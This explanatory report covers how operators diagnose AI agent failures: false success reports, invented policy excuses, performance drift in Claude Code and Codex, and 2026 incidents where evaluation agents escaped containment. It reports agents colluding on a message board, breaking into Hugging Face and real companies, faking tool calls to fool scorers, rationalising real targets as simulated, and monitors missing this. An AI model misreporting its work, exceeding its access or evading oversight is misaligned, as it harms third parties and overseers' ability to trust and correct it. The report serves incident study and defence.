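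The agent may also have no access to the cause of a failure. In the shop example, the harness removed the error before the agent saw it, so if the operator asked why the refunds were wrong, the agent could only guess. That guess could lead the operator to check the wrong part of the system.

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, found such guesses in tests of four older models, including GPT-4o. The tools returned empty, incomplete or malformed data with a success code. With a neutral prompt, only one of 396 replies blamed a policy or limit that didn't exist. After Singh added an instruction to protect privacy and withhold restricted information, 15 of 380 replies (3.95%) did so, and nine of those 15 concerned medical records. An operator who believed one of these replies would check permissions instead of fixing the tool.

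Singh classed 56.6% of replies under the neutral prompt as fabrication, but that figure includes replies that no data was available, which is a reasonable reading of an empty list returned with a success code.

Training can also favour accounts that satisfy the reader. If a grader sees only the final message, a confident claim of success may score higher than an honest report of unfinished work. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as a cause of the false claims in their study but didn't test it. They note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure.

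Such training may work best on situations like those it covers. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the requested file didn't exist. They attribute this to OpenAI's work against deception. But GPT-5 failed to report broken file-reading tools in 62.5% of cases, and the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always help operators diagnose a failure. In Advani's study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success in 79% of its failed runs, the highest rate of any model. It often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The same caution applies inside AI labs, such as when Anthropic relied on what Claude said it believed to explain its agents' intrusions.

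### Leads worth following

Agents' accounts still contain useful information. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback but right that it had destroyed live data, which Masad confirmed. An admission of failure usually deserves more weight than a claim of success, because training probably pushes agents toward claiming success. But an admission isn't proof, since GPT-6 Astra's progress tags often placed finished tasks at an earlier stage.

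Agents can report tool failures fairly reliably when they know about them and have a clear way to do so. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to write either "OK" or "FAILED" as the retrieval status before each answer, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. More than 99% of the answers marked "FAILED" also described the failure honestly. However, every tool reply in the test was unusable, so the test doesn't show how often the model would mark good data as "FAILED".

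Questioning the agent can help too. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 of their episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it did so unprompted. Asking for something the operator can check, such as a payment reference or a list of the files the agent opened, is more useful than asking whether the agent is sure.

### Checks that do not depend on the account

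The operator can treat each part of an agent's account as a claim to test against a source that the agent didn't write.

| Agent's statement | Independent check |
|---|---|
| "I reviewed every file" | Compare the list of files with the tool-call log |
| "The refund has gone through" | Find the payment in the bank's records |
| "All tests pass" | Run them on a clean copy, then add a fault to see whether they catch it |
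| "Privacy rules prevent access" | Call the tool directly and read its raw reply |
| "The data can't be recovered" | Ask the provider what backups exist, and restore one to a separate copy |
| "The new method scores higher" | Run both methods the same number of times |

The strongest check is usually to look at the state of the outside system. Huo and colleagues note that some recent tests of agents already check that state as well as the final output, but that developers still lack practical tools to do this with their own agents. In the shop example, a tool-call log would show that the agent sent the request, but it would also show the misleading "ok". Only the refund database would show that the records were missing.

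An agent can also forge logs if it can write to them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from one incident.

A second AI model that reads the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the outside system. Advani tested five such judges, and when each flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, even the best caught only 13% of false successes, compared with about 10% for flagging at random. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success, and automated trace analysis can have the same weakness if it relies on the agent's wording. A simple classifier trained on word patterns caught 72%, but half of its flags were false alarms, and it was much less accurate when trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or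 the reverse.

When there are too many results to check them all, the operator can check a random sample. If 5% of an agent's 1,000 database updates are missing, checking 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missing updates (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only one update is missing, the same sample has a 6% chance of finding it, so a payment or deletion that could do serious harm needs its own check.

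## Worse performance: a fault, a product change or chance

An operator may find that an agent fails more often than it did a month ago. The provider may have introduced a fault or deliberately changed the product, the tasks may have become harder, or the increase may be due to chance. A chance increase needs no response, and an operator who rewrites a good prompt because of one may make the agent worse.

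### How much an unchanged agent varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. They ran each one ten times on the same 500 software tasks. Although nothing changed between runs, each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory remove the randomness. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two scores from the same unchanged agent will differ by three points or more about 16% of the time. The study used open-weight models that are well behind today's best, so other agents may vary more or less.

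A single operator sees far fewer tasks than the provider does. Suppose 100,000 operators each give an agent 20 tasks a week, and it succeeds at 70% of them. In an ordinary week, about 4,800 operators will see at least half of their tasks fail. If the success rate drops to 67%, that number rises to about 8,700. The provider could notice the 80% increase in bad weeks, but no operator could tell whether the drop had caused theirs.

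Complaints also rise for other reasons, such as a popular post that leads people to see ordinary failures as part of a decline. Complaints can also group different problems together. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, some users reported that sessions hung, and others reported poor work on small tasks.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a drop

The usual formula for the number of independent tasks needed in each group, n, to tell a success rate p₁ from another rate p₂ is:

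n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For a drop from 70% to 67%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,760 tasks in each group. A common shortcut uses 0.21 for both groups and gives about 3,660.

| Drop in success rate | Tasks needed in each group |
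|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 90 |
| 70% to 60% | 350 |
| 70% to 67% | 3,760 |
| 70% to 69% | 33,300 |

With only 50 tasks in each group, the chance of detecting the three-point drop is about 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate.

Running the same tasks on both versions makes a change easier to detect, because differences in task difficulty no longer add noise to the comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends analysing the paired differences. If 9% of tasks go from success to failure and 6% go the other way, the net drop is three points, and about 1,300 tasks run on both versions are enough to detect it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that also repeating each task and averaging the answers can cut the noise to between a quarter and a half of what pairing alone leaves. Small changes still take many runs to detect. According to *Identical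 Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the 500-task test, and a one-point gain about 36.

Marginlab runs a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach about 13.8 points to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, and 2.3 points with 1,400. The tracker would still miss a real change exactly at either threshold about half the time.

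### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse. On 23 April it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in which it attributed the problems to three product changes. The models had not changed, and developers who called them directly through the API were unaffected.

| In effect | Change | Models affected | What users noticed |
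|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less intelligent work |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices, usage limits draining quickly |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

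The lower default effort setting was a product change, meant to keep long reasoning from looking like a freeze. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had produced slightly less intelligent work with much shorter waits, and a notice in the product explained the change. Most users kept the new default, but Anthropic reversed the change after some said they preferred the better work.

The deleted reasoning was a fault. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. Anthropic also stores a processed copy of recent conversations, called a cache, to make the next request cheaper. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, so a user returning after an hour would have to pay to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation by deleting the old reasoning once when the user returned.

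The bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched and the server had to process the text again. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An operator could easily have mistaken the two symptoms for unrelated problems, a weaker model and a lower usage limit.

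The overlapping dates made simple tests misleading. Someone who raised the effort setting on 30 March in an old session would have fixed one cause and left the other in place. If the agent still seemed forgetful, they might have concluded that the effort setting was not part of the problem.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour, so a test that ran a new session without a break would not trigger it. Anthropic called this a corner case, but some users routinely worked in such sessions. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open at the time and estimated spending more time in them than in recently started ones.

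Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One was a server-side test of message queuing that ran only for Anthropic's staff. The other was a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed it even when they tested the public build. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The instruction to write less limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline in performance. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the standing instructions to measure the effect of each (ablation). One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

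That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that runs 20 independent tests on a harmless change has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% level. The same test showed the drop for two models, which makes chance less likely, but Anthropic didn't publish the number of tests or tasks. Removing the instruction was still sensible, because the benefit of shorter messages was small compared with the possible loss of quality.

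Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public build, test every change to the standing instructions on each model, and release risky changes gradually.

### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar problem seven months earlier. Its report *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the servers and software that run its models.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, which gave worse answers. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour of 31 August it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation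 usually went to the same servers, so a few users had a very bad experience while others saw nothing wrong.

On 25 August, a configuration mistake began putting Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious syntax errors into some code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight. Another change that week exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next token. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The postmortem does not give the share of requests affected by either fault.

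An old workaround had hidden the compiler bug. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran around it and whether debugging tools were on. A user who repeated a failed prompt and got a good answer could reasonably have blamed the failure on chance.

Several things delayed the diagnosis. Anthropic's tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Symptoms differed between platforms, and when complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

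An average over all requests is a poor way to find this kind of fault. Suppose the wrong servers cut an agent's success rate from 70% to 40% but handle only 0.8% of tasks. The overall rate falls by 0.24 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 570,000 tasks in each group. Comparing the affected servers with the others would take about 40 tasks in each group.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its production systems. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), objected that Anthropic should have written more conventional unit tests. That is a fair criticism of its response to the compiler bug. A unit test that covers the conditions that trigger the bug can check whether the most likely token is still available without running thousands of tasks.

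### What users believed, and the public audit

In 2025, some users suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread speculation that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Other users blamed themselves. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes a product manager at the software company JetBrains as saying that developers were left guessing whether the fault lay in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools.

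The most detailed evidence from users was an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, raised it in a public complaint to Anthropic on 2 April. According to the complaint (*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik, 2026), Claude produced the analysis from one user's logs. Between early February and mid-March, the number of files the agent read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

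These counts show a large change in behaviour but are much weaker evidence of its cause. The audit attributed the change to reduced reasoning and reported that the decline matched the dates on which Claude Code began hiding its reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. The lower effort setting arrived in the same week, so the matching dates couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

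Much of the decline also came too early for either explanation. The number of files read per edit had fallen to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the effort setting changed. The audit's symptoms align closely with the three causes in the postmortem, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says, but these dates don't fit those causes.

The user's work had also changed. They ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in early March. The "good" period contained about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the first half of the bad one. The audit also cites a script that caught the agent trying to stop early 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the script searches for phrases that its author added in response to incidents, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script wasn't yet in use.

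The audit tested its theory that Anthropic was throttling reasoning at busy times. If so, the agent should have reasoned more outside working hours, but after 8 March estimated reasoning was 17.7% lower in those hours. The audit still concluded that the amount of reasoning depended on load, which looks like fixation. It cited differences between individual hours, one of which had only 13 samples.

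Cherny's reply named a possible cause that the postmortem leaves out. On 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason. That change fits the audit's timing better than any of the three published causes. In another post, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user who had already set effort to high. The model had made up facts on turns where it did no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning the feature off. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the transcripts kept getting poor results.

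Users who thought something had changed were right in both 2025 and 2026, and those who blamed only their own prompts were often wrong. The model itself had not become weaker, as some users believed, but it did give worse results. The 2025 evidence supports Anthropic's denial of throttling. In 2026, Anthropic deliberately reduced the default amount of reasoning and said so at the time, citing shorter waits and lower token use. The public evidence doesn't make clear whether it also wanted to save computing power, and nothing shows that it secretly cut quality when demand was high.

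### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex after releasing a new model in September 2025, although its own use of Codex and its main product figures showed no clear problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's investigation. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as the public, removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off), and linked each user report to the exact hardware that had handled the request.

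The investigators found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Quality also fell each time Codex summarized a long conversation to make room, and this was happening in more sessions. Users were connecting more tools too, so part of the decline may have come from how they used the product.

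The investigation missed at least one serious fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a user called johnzfitch, traced it to a security feature that OpenAI released on 1 October. When Codex started, the feature removed settings that tell programs where to find their software libraries. On some machines, programs run by the agent then used much slower methods, and one calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI fixed the fault in January 2026, the day after johnzfitch reported the cause.

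OpenAI had tested every Codex version from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first with this fault. But the fault appeared only on machines with particular library setups. OpenAI had also checked for delays in its own systems, but that check wouldn't have detected a program running slowly on a user's computer. Its conclusion that no large problem affected Codex as a whole could be correct even though some users had a severe one.

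### Separating the causes

An operator can narrow down the cause by running a fixed set of tasks under two conditions that differ in only one way.

| Comparison | What a reliable difference points to |
|---|---|
| An older harness version and the current one | A change in the harness, such as the instruction to write less |
| Default settings and the previous settings | A changed default, such as the lower reasoning effort |
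| A new session and one left idle for over an hour | A fault in the saved conversation |
| The provider's own service and the same model on another platform | A fault on the provider's servers |
| The public build and the internal one | An experiment or setting that only one of them has |

Pinning a version (preventing it from updating) makes the first comparison possible. The provider's servers can still change, so a pinned copy of Claude Code would not have avoided the 2025 faults. During those faults, comparing Sonnet 4's results with those from Amazon's Bedrock service would have been more useful, since the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of requests there. The two conditions should also alternate over the same hours, because otherwise a temporary server problem could look like a difference between versions.

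An operator needs to know how much results vary by chance before trusting any difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first compares a model with itself, then checks that the method can detect a known change. An operator could run the second check by lowering the model's reasoning effort. If the test tasks don't show that change, they won't reveal a similar one made by the provider. The method also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change. Without that limit, an operator who runs too few tasks to detect a problem can mistake the result for proof that nothing is wrong.

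A few tasks can distort the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one setup led another by 0.054 on average across a group of tasks, but by 0.300 on one of them. The operator should check each task's results and rerun any tasks that dominate the average.

Change logs help an operator choose what to test first. Anthropic publishes one for each version of Claude Code. But a log lists the changes a company meant to make, so it wouldn't describe a bug that keeps deleting reasoning, and it may leave out changes to servers. Updates are also so frequent that almost any bad week will fall close to one by chance.

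When several changes were released together, removing one at a time from the full product is a safer test than adding each to an older version. Anthropic found that the instruction to write less did harm in combination with other prompt changes, so adding it alone to the old prompt might not have revealed the problem.

Operators should also retest their workarounds once the provider announces a fix. The script in the audit told the agent that any failing test was its own fault and that it must keep working. This may have helped while the agent was making excuses, but once the agent is working properly, the script could lead it to make needless changes to code that was already broken when it started work.

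## Accident or misconduct: how two laboratories first explained their agents' intrusions

Operators usually have time to run comparisons when an agent's success rate falls, but if an agent breaks into a computer it should never have touched, someone has to decide quickly whether the setup failed or the agent misbehaved. If the setup was faulty, work can resume after a repair. But an agent that carries on despite signs that it is out of bounds may find another way in after the repair.

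In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that its agents had broken into other organizations' systems during internal evaluations, and both companies at first attributed the intrusions too much to the evaluation setup. The evaluations measured how well the models could hack, so the companies told agents to attack practice targets and turned off some of the safeguards that customers' agents have. Failures in such evaluations are unusually hard to diagnose, because an agent that does exactly what it is asked to do also looks like an attacker.

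### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

The main evaluation in the OpenAI case was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without open internet access. A shared internal server supplied any software packages the agents needed.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. According to the company, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board that agents had improvised on the server. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.

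On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the evaluation's agents were exchanging messages through the server and using it to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

Late on 4 July, the server failed under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and other signs that someone had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness and started a rebuilt server. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. By early on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

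Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked its responders' analysis, and the responders did not know that the agents they were studying were OpenAI's. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI staff traced another alarm to an ExploitGym run and stopped the evaluation. They saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had come across the name of OpenAI's server while investigating.

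The table judges each decision by what staff knew at the time.

| Date | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw the message board and forbidden internet use, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp either the board's existence or its importance | Error of communication |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alarm to an evaluation and let it continue | Right source, but an error of severity |
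| 5–6 July | Staff treated the outage as a compromised server and repaired it | Error of cause, because the diagnosis was incomplete |
| 7 July | Evaluations resumed | Error of severity, made worse by poor communication |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face about its own data | Reasonable |
| 19 July | Staff stopped the evaluation without connecting it to Hugging Face | Reasonable |
| 20 July | The two companies compared credentials | Correct diagnosis |

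### Why the early warnings led nowhere

The decision of 27 June is the easiest to understand and probably the most important. Tracing the alarm to a hacking test didn't show that the activity was harmless, though it may have seemed to explain the alarm, since scanning is expected in such a test. The responders had also found agents communicating with one another, which the evaluation was meant to prevent.

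Eight days after that finding, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They saw only the damaged server, so they had good reason to find a weakness and fix it. The repair worked for that weakness, but it did not change what the agents were trying to do, and the agents soon found another.

Resuming on 7 July is harder to defend. The repairs included limits on the requests agents could make to the server, so staff evidently suspected that agents had caused the damage. An agent taking control of a server during a test is evidence about how the agent behaves, as well as evidence that the server needs an update.

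The warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. OpenAI describes the warnings that turned out to matter but doesn't say how many alarms from other hacking tests came to nothing, so outsiders can't tell how unusual the June alarm looked. The company does acknowledge that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

But even a small chance of a real escape could have justified a pause, so the on-call staff did not need to believe that an escape was likely. If letting an escape continue does 200 times as much harm as a needless pause, pausing is the better choice whenever the chance of an escape exceeds 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

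OpenAI has since adopted a rule that follows this logic. The company expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face intrusion. The new rule looks more important than the faster alert, since the June alarm came two weeks before the intrusion and people decided to let the evaluation run.

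Even after the correct diagnosis, staff overestimated how much they had contained. By 23 July they had reported that all work using the main model's family had stopped. On 29 July they found and shut down another version that was still in use.

### What outside investigators found

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives a second account. The investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted on the main message board.

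They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. Of 533 agents already active there, more than 90% joined in. The agents' written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat on the test, and because they tended to help their peers.

The two reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face to get past this check, but OpenAI had not set one up.

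What the agents wanted affects the remedy. If they wanted the solutions, keeping solutions out of reach would remove much of their motive. It would help less if they already had the answers and wanted to make cheating look legitimate. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and METR found faked tool calls in the same incident. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote about fooling the scoring program, not people.

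An innocent fault plays an important part in both accounts. ExploitGym's developers accidentally included some tasks that are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The broken tasks help explain why agents got stuck and started looking for other routes, but a stuck agent can instead report failure and stop.

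The investigation can't confirm or correct the table above, because OpenAI's response to the incident was outside its scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators said that no redaction affected their conclusions except where they noted it. The investigators also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved. Running a model again can show whether it would have acted differently given different evidence, which a transcript of a single run can't show.

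### Anthropic's explanation in July

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Each began as a game in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

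Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model lost contact with its target, then broke into a company's application and later stopped when it recognized that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had given Claude false information about the internet connection and asked it to attack something, and Claude never pursued a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic called Claude's belief that the real systems were simulated "arguably" reasonable. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

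The same report contained evidence against this reading. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, before convincing itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what it wanted, but still treated the model's statements about the simulation as a record of what the model believed.

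On 9 September, Anthropic revised its explanation, concluding that two kinds of misalignment had also contributed. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even though this could do harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said.

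Anthropic attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. Publishing a week after the search began was useful to other laboratories, but the company could have done so without committing to a cause. Haste also affected the search, which missed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic found that incident in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

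### Running the model again with different evidence

In the most informative tests behind the revision, researchers took a transcript up to a chosen action, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue. They repeated this many times and counted how often the model still took the harmful action. If a mistaken belief causes an attack, evidence against the belief should make the attack less common.

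Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, researchers added signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its actions changed much less, and it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Harmful actions stayed at about 45% |
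| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | Attempts to publish by the original route fell to 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | Engagement with the real site barely changed (69% to 67%) |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Engagement fell from 69% to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Research model | The real company's name replaced with an invented one | The model stopped in 0% of reruns, down from 5.5% |
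| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | The model stopped in 100% of reruns |

The results distinguish cases that looked alike in July. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more evidence of that made little difference. It treated the target as part of the exercise and mostly stopped when something contradicted that assumption. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented its attack.

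Mythos 5 is harder to excuse, although the reruns don't prove that it knew the target was real. A model can say that a target might be real while thinking that it probably isn't, and the plain statement did stop Mythos 5 from publishing by the original route. But it was willing to go ahead after acknowledging that it might be attacking real people's computers, which is reckless even if everything it said about the simulation was sincere.

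The reruns also weakened the main reason for optimism in July, showing that the July report had treated a lucky outcome as a sign of good judgement. When researchers restarted the research model at the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of it ending within 120 actions would be about even. Anthropic points out that the chances may not be independent, in which case the model might have continued indefinitely.

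In another test, researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's recent activity seems to have outweighed the instruction. An operator who sees an agent obey a correction therefore can't assume that it will still obey several steps later.

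These experiments also have weaknesses. Each rerun starts with a history of actions the model has already taken, which may make it more likely to continue. In longer reruns, another Claude model invented the tool results, and AI graders classified most of the behaviour. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates, because a grader's errors are likely to affect both conditions similarly.

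### Asking the model, and looking inside it

Researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies rated 79% of the results as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly described the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions.

Part of that gap comes from the design, because the copies had to answer a question that nobody had asked the original agent. In 27% of its actions, the agent did not address the issue. The other 72% are more telling, because in those it described the results as part of a simulation. The model could recognize the evidence, but it interpreted it differently in the middle of a long attack.

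In another test, researchers paused copies of the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time the model published the package, around action 1,400.

The answers also depended on how the question was worded. When researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read, the share acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. Contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of a belief, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which one is honest.

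A model's confession can be just as unreliable. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said that it had authorization. When researchers then asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. Because the question strongly suggested the answer, the concession is poor evidence of what Opus 4.7 had believed during the attack.

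The evidence from inside the models is the weakest. One tool turns a model's internal activity into a written description. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions. Some descriptions referred to the model building a justification, which may have meant only that it was writing an argument. Anthropic regards these findings as inconclusive on their own.

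An automated monitor made much the same mistake as the July report. Anthropic tested the monitor, which uses another Claude model to review transcripts after a run, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It judged the actions harmless because of the agent's talk of a simulation. When researchers removed the agent's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But hiding the reasoning isn't a general solution, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

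Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different document and is based solely on it, so it does not test the September conclusions.

### Security failure, misaligned model or both

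Some security specialists see little new in these events. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and saw the same problem in Anthropic's disclosure. This view has good support. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the harness and instructions from OpenAI's customer products.

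People who studied the agents' behaviour tend to be more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a "major warning shot". According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

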